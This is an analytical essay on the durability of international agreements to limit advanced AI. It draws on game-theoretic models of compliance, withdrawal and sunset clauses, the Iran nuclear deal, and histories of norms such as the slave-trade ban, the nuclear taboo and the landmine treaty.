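The United States has damaged the World Trade Organization while remaining a member. Since December 2019, American objections to new judges have left the WTO without a working appeal body, so a country that loses a case can keep the ruling from becoming final by appealing it. The EU, China and others agreed in 2020 to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but they cannot make the United States join. The threat of retaliation that made George W. Bush drop his steel tariffs in 2003 depended on a final ruling, which the WTO can no longer guarantee.

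So far, Keohane is right that meetings and routine work outlast the leader's support, but money and enforcement have been much harder to replace. It is still early to judge, because many failed organisations took decades to collapse and the United States is still a member of the most important organisations.

### An agreement that rests on the chip lead

An agreement on AI that relied on American control of the chip supply would be externally enforced against China but not against the United States, which would be both a party and the enforcer. China would keep the agreement only while it needed foreign chips, and it would have a strong incentive to develop its own.

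Evidence from 2026 suggests that this lead is large but already weak as a threat. Epoch AI attributes at least 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to China. The time China would need to match everyone else combined depends on how much faster its stock grows.

| China's stock grows faster than everyone else's by | Years to match them |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent a year | 30 |
| 25 per cent a year | 13 |
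| 50 per cent a year | 7 |
| 100 per cent a year | 4 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Bessent's estimate that China is probably many years behind fits at least the first three. He also says China is ordering few of the NVIDIA chips it may still buy. If so, the United States gains little by threatening to withhold them. In the arms-limit game, a country gains 2 by cheating while the other complies. Suppose that losing its entire chip supply would lower China's payoff by 5, and that losing part of it would lower the payoff proportionally. The threat then deters China only while foreign chips make up more than two-fifths of its supply.

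The November limits on chips that Chinese customers rent abroad suggest that American officials think China still relies partly on foreign computing. But China already has enough chips to break any ceiling that researchers have proposed. If each of its 1.1 million chips matched an H100, together they could finish a run of 10^27 operations in about eleven days.

The United States might gain more by using its lead in chips to bargain than to threaten. It could offer to sell chips to China in return for placing inspectors in Chinese chip factories, and the inspectors would remain after the lead had gone. China will value that offer less each year as its own output grows, so the United States has reason to make it early. If the United States instead forced an agreement on China by withholding chips, the result would resemble the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, with a resentful China waiting until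 it was strong enough to leave.

The other features that helped in 1815 would matter too. China would need a part in writing the rules and regular meetings where it could ask for changes as its share of compute grew. Enforcement would have to rest on what both countries would keep, such as inspectors and the ability to restart their own programmes. Ikenberry would advise the leading state to bind itself first, for example by opening American laboratories to Chinese inspectors while it is still ahead. China might discount such a gesture because a new president could end it, as the withdrawals since 2025 show.

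A technical body with many members and good staff would be more likely to survive a quarrel between the two governments, and a country that left might later return. The MIRI draft would create a body with a large technical staff, but its Council would begin with only two members. Even a well-designed body could not carry on without either country, as the WHO has done without the United States since January. The WHO can track epidemics without American money, but if the United States or China abandoned a ceiling on AI, the ceiling would restrain only the other country, which would soon abandon it too.

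## Expiry, withdrawal and renegotiation

States often abandon an agreement because terms that suited them at signing no longer do. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles bound the United States and Russia but not China, which went on to build hundreds of missiles with the banned ranges. The United States left in 2019, after its officials complained that Russia was cheating and that China could build missiles the United States could not. The British research institute Chatham House, in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026), attributes part of the decline of arms control to strategists who came to find such treaties too constraining. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the former Pentagon official Austin Long thinks the limits in New START, which expired in 2026, suited an earlier time.

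Suzanne Werner similarly found in *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999) that settlements of wars between states were more likely to fail when the balance of power later shifted, which gave one side a reason to demand new terms. If the parties have no agreed way to renegotiate, the side that wants change has to accept the existing terms, cheat or leave.

### Ways to let an agreement bend

To plan for change, negotiators can give an agreement a fixed term, after which it ends unless the parties renew it, or leave it open-ended and set a date to review it. An escape clause lets a party suspend a rule for a while. Under WTO rules, for example, a government can temporarily raise a tariff when a surge of imports seriously injures an industry. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave the agreement after giving notice. Negotiators can also include an automatic penalty, which follows a breach unless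 the parties vote to stop it.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Barbara Koremenos, 2005) explains fixed terms as a response to uncertainty about who will gain. In its model, states prefer a fixed term when the division of gains could shift a lot relative to the cost of renegotiating, and when they dislike risk. A fixed term is less useful to them if they could not tell, when it ends, whether the agreement had caused the shift. Koremenos's evidence from a random sample of treaties broadly supports the model.

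In the 1960s Italy and West Germany were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons for ever under the untried Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the negotiators set a term of 25 years. In 1995 the members, having seen how the treaty worked, extended it indefinitely.

Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral treaties registered with the UN since 1945, or fewer than one for every three treaties. Exits can cluster when a danger grows, as when five European states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine ban. Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance, because states will join more treaties, and accept deeper ones, if they can leave when things go badly.

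Suppose a government expects a treaty to be worth 3 a year to it, compared with 1 a year outside, but sees a 30 per cent chance that circumstances will change at once and make membership worth −5 a year. Over ten years, staying out is worth 10, and joining without the right to leave is worth only 6 on average. If the government can leave on a year's notice, joining is worth 22.2. With seven years' notice it is still worth 11.4, so a notice period can be quite long without deterring governments from joining.

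This insurance has a drawback for the other members, who have to allow for the chance that a partner will leave. In the arms-limit game, suppose each state values next year's payoff at 0.95 of this year's. If the states discover a breach within a year, complying is still the better choice as long as the chance of an exit is below about 47 per cent a year. If discovery takes four years, that threshold falls to about 11 per cent. A deeper agreement also lowers the threshold, because it raises the payoff for cheating. If that payoff rose from 5 to 9, the threshold would fall from 47 per cent to 21, even with discovery within a year. So the right to leave helps negotiators agree on deeper terms, but states must be more confident that their partners will stay for those terms to hold.

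### The last round

A known final date causes a different problem. Suppose both states know that their arms limit will end for good after its tenth year. Neither state can later punish a breach in the tenth year, so each faces the single-round game and cheats. In the ninth year, each knows that the other will cheat the next year regardless, so it loses nothing by cheating in the ninth year too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so two perfectly calculating states would never comply, and each would get 10 over the decade instead of 30.

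Suppose the agreement has no final date but a 10 per cent chance of ending each year. It would still last ten years on average, but no year is certain to be the last, so a state that cheats always has something to lose. With the same 10 per cent risk, the discount factor in the repeated game came to about 0.86, well above the 0.5 that compliance requires.

Real people don't reason back all ten steps. In laboratory versions of the game, players usually cooperate until shortly before the end, then start cheating. A fixed term is therefore less harmful than the theory implies, but an agreement is still weakest in its last few years.

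The prospect of renewal removes much of the problem. The table shows how likely renewal has to be for a state to comply even in the last year of a term. It assumes that the parties can renew repeatedly for terms of the same length, and that cheating is discovered within a year and rules out any renewal.

| Length of each term | Lowest chance of renewal at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 53% |
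| 2 years | 36% |
| 5 years | 20% |
| 10 years | 12% |

The chance needed is smaller for a longer term because there is more to lose. These figures would be much higher for a breakout that could settle a contest permanently.

### The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The limits were to expire on different dates, under provisions known as sunset clauses.

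| What Iran accepted | For how long |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent, and a stock of no more than 300 kg | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium mills | 25 years |

The deal's provisions had staggered end dates, so they would not all expire in the same year, and inspections would continue after the limits ended. But President Obama conceded in 2015 that Iran's breakout time could shrink almost to zero from about the thirteenth year. Defenders of the deal pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still bind Iran, while critics saw the deal as a delay that Iran only had to wait out.

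The deal also had an automatic penalty called snapback. If one of Iran's partners told the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran. Snapback therefore prevented a guarantor from blocking punishment, but it applied only to Iran, and the United States faced no comparable penalty for leaving.

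Donald Trump, who succeeded Obama in 2017, withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. He objected to the deal's sunset clauses and its lack of limits on missiles. Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in a 2015 open letter that the next president could revoke it.

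Iran kept to the limits for about a year, hoping that Europe would make up for the lost trade, and then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. When President Joe Biden tried to restore the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw from it again, and Biden's negotiators could not give one.

The right to use snapback was due to lapse on 18 October 2025, so the European members also faced a last round. After that date, Russia could have vetoed any attempt to bring back the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed talks. Iran did not satisfy them, so they triggered snapback in late August, and the sanctions returned a month later. Without the deadline they might have waited, particularly as Israel and the United States had bombed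 Iran's nuclear sites that June.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Trump said a main reason was to prevent an Iranian bomb (Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026)). In mid-June a memorandum ended more than three months of fighting and allowed 60 days for talks (Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026)). Its draft terms required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). A later president could therefore withdraw the American concession more easily than Iran could recover its uranium. By November the two governments were still negotiating (Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026)).

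Russia and China dispute whether the UN sanctions on Iran are legally in force. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, but the Council's sanctions committee was paralysed (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions, which 11 of the 15 members supported (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Snapback had restored the sanctions without being subject to a veto, but the Council still had to agree on who would monitor them. The United States then proposed a separate multinational body to monitor them (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

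### A government that no longer believes

The Iran deal failed even though Iran was complying, because a new American president did not think it was worth having. An AI agreement would face the same danger, since fear of catastrophe is much of what would make it self-enforcing. In the breakout model with an equal split, replacing a president who puts the added risk at 60 per cent with one who puts it at 10 per cent creates a strong temptation to cheat, even if nothing about the agreement or the other side has changed. Forethought has the same worry about Plan A's threat to destroy data centres.

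Suppose each American presidential election has a one-in-four chance of producing a president who would leave the agreement. Plan A's decade includes the elections of 2032 and 2036, so the agreement would have a 44 per cent chance of failing for this reason alone. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of failure from all causes at about 48 per cent. A thirty-year pause would have to survive at least seven elections, and would have about a 13 per cent chance of surviving seven. China changes leaders less often, but few institutions there could stop a leader who decided to leave.

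New presidents can also save agreements. Biden and Putin extended New START days before it was due to expire in 2021 (McFaul 2026, *The Tragic End of the New START Treaty*).

A long enough withdrawal delay can outlast a president. Members of the Paris Agreement on climate change could not give notice until three years after it took effect, and the notice then ran for a year. Trump announced the first American exit in June 2017, but it did not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost, and Biden soon rejoined. When Trump returned to office in 2025, only the one-year notice remained, and the United States was out again by early 2026. Friedman wants an AI agreement to have withdrawal periods and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. Laws would help to slow a president down, but a government that feared the other side was already cheating would find a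 four-year wait hard to accept.

### When to loosen the limits on AI

An agreement that limits AI until it is safe needs a way to determine when it is safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight arms and environmental agreements and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a limit on training compute, and asks what should trigger an increase in that limit. The main options have different strengths.

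| Trigger for raising the limit | Reflects the real danger | Easy to check | Leaves states free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium |

These are Finke's own judgements. The "medium" for an absence of incidents seems generous, since a quiet period under a strict limit is little evidence of what would happen without it, as Finke accepts. Someone who wanted the limit to stay could also cause incidents on purpose. AI companies would work to meet the letter of any test. A fixed date is easy to check, but developers who expected no renewal could spend the last years preparing to race, which would bring back the final-round problem without anyone breaking a rule.

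Progress on safety is the best guide to the danger, but there is no agreed way to measure that progress. Finke considers a test in which people try to make a system produce harmful output. Testers once spent 3,000 hours on a system without anyone succeeding on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation drafted conditions for loosening them. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. A government that wanted to race could reject every draft and then refuse the extension, so this design favours the less cautious side.

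A party could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest that a leading data centre has been built, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied, only about a quarter had shorter notice periods. Four months would cover the three months that laboratories needed to restart in the earlier example of a response window, but leave little time to argue.

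### An open end or a timetable

The MIRI draft has no end date, though a state could leave on a year's notice. Scher and colleagues would judge whether the danger had passed by signs such as an established consensus that alignment methods work. Having no end date avoids a known last round and keeps the limits in place when the two governments disagree about safety. But it would be hard for future governments to keep giving up the benefits of stronger AI to avoid a danger that the halt itself had kept them from seeing.

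Plan A has a timetable because the AI Futures Project expects any treaty to fail eventually. It argues, in a passage of the plan quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, that it is better for the race to resume sooner in good conditions than later in chaotic ones. It says Plan S, its stricter shutdown, would be preferable if the deal were stable and early progress in AI did little for safety. But it thinks even a well-run shutdown would plausibly collapse within about a decade.

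A public date for superintelligence would make the last round unusually dangerous, because a state that built it first might never face punishment. Forethought estimates that a breakout would also take the least time then. Plan A reduces the danger by keeping the date flexible and by having the governments hand control of things like nuclear weapons to AI systems they trust before anyone builds superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten, those systems could then wait until 2100 if necessary. If this worked, there would be no last round between human governments, but both governments would first have to trust the same AI systems, or each other's.

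### Who decides when the two disagree

A timetable does not settle the disputes that arise along the way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A lacks decision procedures, and cites one of the plan's own examples. In 2031 a Chinese company discovers how to make AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president telephones Xi, and "They yell at each other" until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic argues that a real agreement should narrow what the parties can fight about, and that neither government would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would settle disputes.

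The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. It thinks openness about research and the threat of destruction would improve on today's race even if governments had to improvise case by case. That may be true, but the critic was partly questioning whether anyone would sign.

The Iran deal had a procedure for disputes over access to suspicious sites. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree within 14 days, an eight-member commission had seven days to advise on a solution, by five votes if necessary, and Iran then had three days to comply. Iran, Russia and China together could not block a decision, because the other five members had enough votes. Two parties who disagree cannot form a majority, and the critic doubts that Washington or Beijing would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

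Two governments can still agree in advance on what happens when they disagree. They could forbid any new method until both approve it, or allow it until both object. In the example from 2031, the first rule would stop the Chinese company and the second would let it continue. The first rule is safer, but it would let either government delay a harmless method to win a concession elsewhere. A time limit on each objection, after which the objecting government had to publish its evidence, would make that harder.

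## How an enforced rule becomes an internalised norm

Voting rules, deadlines and penalties sustain an agreement only as long as somebody applies them. Some rules that once needed enforcement no longer do. The Royal Navy once had to stop the Atlantic slave trade by force, and today no government would think of reopening it. If a limit on AI became as widely accepted, it would depend much less on who had won the last election or who controlled the supply of chips.

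An internalised norm is one that parties keep as a matter of course, not from fear or self-interest. *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (Koh, 1999) uses traffic to illustrate this. People may drive on the left by coincidence, because it is convenient, or to avoid a ticket or a crash, but Koh reserves the word "obedience" for those who have made the rule part of their own values. A driver who brakes from 100 miles an hour to 60 at the sight of a police car is complying with the speed limit but has not internalised it, because they don't keep to it when nobody is watching.

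This suggests a test: does the rule hold when breaking it would pay and nobody would punish the breach?

| Why a state keeps the rule | If nobody would punish a breach | If breaking it also began to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a penalty | Breaks it if there is anything to gain | Breaks it |
| Interest in what the rule does | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| Habit | Keeps it | Keeps it until somebody reconsiders |
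| Internalised norm | Keeps it | Usually keeps it, because a breach seems wrong |

Of the reasons for complying with a rule, habit is the hardest to tell apart from a norm. An official may renew a permit every year without any view on whether the rule behind it is right, and will stop when a new minister asks what it is for. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm carries a sense of "ought", so breaches bring disapproval and governments feel they have to justify them. In the 1990s the United States kept explaining why it needed landmines in South Korea, which showed that it recognised the new norm against them.

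When a norm is fully internalised, even the explanations stop, because nobody proposes breaking it. The strongest norms are therefore the hardest to test.

### How a norm spreads between states

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a norm's life cycle in three stages. In the first, campaigners whom they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

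If enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Other governments then adopt it without much pressure at home, because they want other states and their own citizens to see them as legitimate, or they want to belong. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and no longer debate it.

Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty states gave women the vote in the 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, all with strong domestic campaigns. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, some without such a campaign.

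Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm, but they admit that nobody has explained why tipping occurs. They add that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For a limit on advanced AI, those states are the United States and China, so a cascade among the other 190 or so would achieve little by itself.

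The cycle can also stop early. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's votes also campaigned against alcohol, but that campaign never reached a tipping point.

### How a norm takes root inside a state

A government that has accepted a norm may be out of office in four years, so the norm has to become part of the law and of officials' habits to last. Koh divides this process into three steps. First, someone provokes an interaction, for example by suing a government or challenging it at an international meeting. A court or other body then interprets the rule. Finally, that interpretation becomes part of domestic law and official routine.

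The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty became something like an internalised norm in the United States. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based defences. Senators and former negotiators objected, Congress refused to pay for tests that the old reading prohibited, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. American institutions had held a president to the treaty without the Soviet Union imposing any penalty, but they could not stop George W. Bush from leaving it eight years later.

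One objection, raised on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, is that Koh never explains how judges and bureaucrats become so used to complying that they do it against their state's interest. Koh does name the people who drive the process, including campaigners, sympathetic officials and networks of experts, but their role explains the pressure on officials better than it explains any change in what officials value.

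Beth Simmons argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that human rights treaties matter because citizens can use them. Ratification puts an issue on the national agenda, gives lawyers something to cite in court, and encourages people to organise. Japan passed an equal employment law in 1985 so that it could ratify the UN convention on discrimination against women. The law only asked employers to try to treat women equally in hiring and promotion, but it gave campaigners a basis for demanding more, and parliament strengthened it in 1997. Simmons finds the largest effects in countries that are partly democratic or in transition, because citizens of stable democracies mostly have the rights already and citizens of stable dictatorships cannot safely demand them.

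### Does ratification change anything?

Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) covered 166 countries over nearly forty years, and its findings were gloomier. After allowing for other factors, countries that had ratified human rights treaties often behaved no better than those that had not, and sometimes worse. Ratifying earns a government praise, and since monitoring is weak, the praise may reduce the pressure on it to improve its behaviour.

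Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks replied that ratification is one moment in a long process. A government may reform before it ratifies, and a comparison that starts at ratification would miss that change. They also doubted the data, which came largely from reports of abuse. Christopher Fariss later showed how much changes in monitoring can affect such data. If torture falls from 100 cases a year to 80 while monitors go from finding 30 per cent of cases to finding 60, for example, reported cases rise from 30 to 48. When Fariss allowed for monitors' rising standards, he found that countries that had ratified the convention against torture respected rights more, though this does not prove that the treaty was the cause.

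Simmons corrected for selection, though such corrections remain open to doubt. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the average effect across all countries can be near zero even if treaties help in countries where citizens can use them. China has few independent courts or campaign groups that could hold the government to an AI agreement, so this kind of domestic pressure would work mainly on the American side.

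### The slave trade

Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years trying to end other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. About 5,000 Britons died, mostly from disease, and the effort cost an average of about 1.8 per cent of national income a year.

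Only a small part of that money, about 0.05 per cent of national income, went on the navy, the courts and the diplomacy that enforced the rule. Most of the rest was the higher price of sugar and the business that Britain gave up by keeping the rule while its rivals did not. British ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850, as slave colonies elsewhere expanded.

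Kaufmann and Pape find that concern for Africans does not explain why Britain accepted this. The core of the abolitionist movement were Protestant Dissenters, mostly middle-class townspeople outside the established church, who saw the slave trade as one part of a corrupt society they wanted to reform. At several points a mainstream political faction needed their support and took up their cause to get it. This suggests that a costly rule does better when its supporters have domestic reasons to want it.

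The results at sea were modest. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols took up over 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak, captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But slavers switched flags whenever one country signed a treaty, and they shipped about 525,000 people a decade between 1811 and 1850. Over those four decades, they carried roughly 14 people across for every one the navy freed in the whole campaign.

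Brazil, the largest remaining market, had banned slave imports in 1831, but officials ignored the law so openly that Brazilians are said to have called it a law "for the English to see". In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports and seized slave ships. Brazil passed a second law that year and enforced it. Imports fell from around 54,000 people in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. Historians still argue over how much of the fall was due to the warships and how much to Brazilian politics. Cuba, the last big market, stopped importing slaves in 1867.

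Opinion had been changing too. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes a growing international consensus from the mid-1840s that slavery was a crime against humanity, and a network of treaties that stretched from Europe to the Americas, Africa and the Arab world. Force and persuasion worked together, but it was enforcement that lasted long enough for the planters and traders who profited from the trade to lose their business or find another one. After Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, hardly anyone with political influence there had reason to want the trade back.

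The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were still in forced labour in 2021, but traffickers hide what they do, and governments that tolerate or use forced labour deny it.

### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls the usual explanation, deterrence, wrong or incomplete. Nuclear states have fought many enemies who could not retaliate in kind. For example, Tannenwald points out that fear of retaliation does not explain why Britain used no nuclear weapons against Argentina in the 1982 Falklands War.

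Tannenwald's later book compares four occasions when American leaders considered nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam, and the Gulf War of 1991. According to the book, the taboo emerged during the Korean War, grew between 1953 and 1960, and became institutionalised between 1960 and 1989. Early on, American leaders saw it as an obstacle, and in 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. By 1964 President Lyndon Johnson was telling voters that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon.

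There were often practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons, too. In Korea the United States had few bombs to spare and few good targets for them. Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, and learned that it would take a considerable number of small weapons to do serious damage to a single armoured division. Powell had the study destroyed, perhaps because of the taboo, or perhaps because he had found that the weapons were no use.

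Survey experiments try to separate an internalised norm from concern about consequences by changing one fact at a time. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) described to Americans a terrorist nuclear laboratory that the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear weapons, with equal civilian deaths. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90 per cent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent. Those who objected mostly feared setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies.

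*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) made the choice harsher. Its respondents read about a war that Iran had started. The president could end it by invading, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or by bombing a city. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), 2,957 American adults faced a similar choice, but the number of soldiers at risk varied.

| Experiment | Iranian civilians killed | American soldiers saved | Support for the nuclear strike |
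|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino | 100,000 | 20,000 | 60% |
| Sagan and Valentino | 2 million | 20,000 | Almost 60% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | 100,000 | Number not mentioned | 13.8% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | 100,000 | 40,000 | 50% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | 2 million | Number not mentioned | 14.8% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | 2 million | 40,000 | 35.9% |

The 2017 figures, which Sagan gave in a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), measure approval of a strike. The newer figures measure a preference for bombing over continuing the ground war, which is a stricter standard. About 70 per cent of preferences in the newer experiment were still for the ground war, but more than a fifth of people chose the bomb to save only 100 soldiers.

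Support also depended on which options people were offered. Among people first offered only the strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6 per cent preferred it to the ground war. When the experimenters added a strike that would kill 100,000, total support for using nuclear weapons rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike seemed acceptable by comparison. Someone who regarded nuclear weapons as unthinkable would not have changed their mind. An adviser who drew up a president's options could therefore weaken the taboo without arguing against it.

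Foreign opinion may not restrain a government as much as officials once assumed. A 1950 American policy paper quoted in Schwartz (2024) predicted that nuclear use would be less acceptable abroad than at home. But in Schwartz's experiments in the United States and India, summarised in Lawfare, 37 to 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use, and support was no lower when an allied or partner country used the weapons. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons.

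By Koh's test, the American public has not internalised the rule. This does not refute Tannenwald, whose evidence is about leaders. Leaders would have to live with the consequences of their decision, unlike people answering an online survey. The best reading is probably that the taboo is real among officials, that it has never had to prevent nuclear use without deterrence and the weapons' limited usefulness also discouraging it, and that an angry public would not defend it in a long and bloody war.

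### The landmine ban

The campaign against anti-personnel mines, which aid groups founded in 1992, moved much faster. About 60 states, a third of the total, supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the Ottawa treaty that December. Photographs of maimed children helped, as did support from Britain and France, which had produced mines, and from Nelson Mandela's South Africa. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

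Members have complied well with the treaty. They have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and investigators have confirmed very few cases of a member's forces laying new ones. Even some non-members stopped producing or exporting mines.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They argued that keeping the ban would give an advantage to Russia, which had laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale. Ukraine said it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension and does not let a country at war leave until the war ends.

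All five had joined after the cascade of 1997, Finland and Poland only in 2012, as the last two EU members outside the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that states joining at that stage often do so to belong. When the danger grew, the five valued the mines more than belonging. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in. It may have been more attached to the treaty because it had hosted the talks that produced it, but it also had less use for mines because its border with Russia is short and remote.

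The norm still had some force in the countries that left. They gave the required six months' notice, explained themselves at length and promised to protect civilians, which is how governments behave when they still expect disapproval. About 160 members have stayed, but most of them have no hostile army next door, so their commitment has not been tested in the same way.

### What speeds a norm up and what reverses it

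| Rule | Time to spread | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for women | 82 years to reach twenty states | 48 more states in twenty years |
| Ban on the slave trade | 60 years from Britain's ban to the end of the Atlantic trade | No government defends the trade |
| No use of nuclear weapons | About 15 years to become an established expectation | Unbroken, but with weak public support |
| Ban on landmines | 5 years to a treaty | Five members left within three decades |

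The speed of a campaign is weak evidence of how deeply states have internalised its norm. States signed the landmine treaty quickly partly because most of them had little use for mines, much as they easily keep the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues describe.

Finnemore and Sikkink cite evidence that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well when the link between the act and the harm is short and obvious. Simple rules spread more easily than complicated ones, and a new rule spreads more easily if it resembles an old one. Governments had outlawed poison before they banned chemical weapons, and campaigners pointed to the similarity. Professional training can then pass a norm on to people who never took part in the argument for it.

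The landmine withdrawals show that a norm can be reversed when a threatened state faces a rival that never accepted the rule. The norm against the slave trade became secure after the people who gained from breaking it had gone, which suggests that norms are safer when there is less to gain from breaking them. Mines, however, remain as useful to an army as they were in 1997.

### Which limits on AI could become norms

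Human control of weapons has the best prospects of becoming an internalised norm. The rule is simple, and it fits what officers already learn about responsibility for orders. In 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump, who has reversed much of what Biden did, accepted a similar but broader promise with Xi in November 2026. Also in 2024, 166 states, far more than a third of all states, voted for a UN resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons, though it binds nobody. Neither government has explained how the Trump–Xi promise will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It will be harder to keep if automated weapons react faster than officers can, because an army that keeps people in the decision may then lose to one that does not.

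A rule against secret training runs would be harder to internalise. A training run hurts nobody directly, and the catastrophe it might lead to is disputed, with no photographs to show people. The limit would be a number that experts kept revising, and people rarely feel that exceeding a technical threshold is shameful.

Researchers could still come to regard secrecy itself as wrong, and even a weak norm against it would be useful. Suppose a hidden project needs 50 skilled people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and telling somebody. The chance that at least one does so is about 92 per cent. The true figure would be lower because a government would try to recruit people who approved of the project. It would also fall as AI took over the work and fewer people were needed. With ten people, the chance is 40 per cent.

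Scientists have sometimes held back from research without a law requiring it. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Laboratories apparently did so until participants at a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed on safety rules the next year. But the pause was short, few laboratories could do the work, and nobody was yet making money from it.

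Google offers a less encouraging precedent. In 2018 it promised not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. The staff letter of July 2026 shows that many AI workers want restraint, but it does not commit them to refuse any work.

Inspectors and regulators might more readily adopt a norm of reporting awkward findings. The AI Futures Project's own list of ways Plan A could fail includes regulators who defer to the companies and officials who explain away warnings. A profession that trained its members to report such findings, as good auditors and accident investigators do, would make the evidence harder to ignore. This norm would be less ambitious than one against building powerful AI, and it would depend on the inspectors keeping their access.

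### Whether a norm could arrive in time

Secrecy slows the growth of a norm because governments conform to what they see others do. Everyone would know if a state had used a nuclear weapon, so each year without such use strengthens the expectation that states will not use them. A year without a known breach of a limit on AI training is much weaker evidence of compliance, and each side may suspect the other of cheating undetected.

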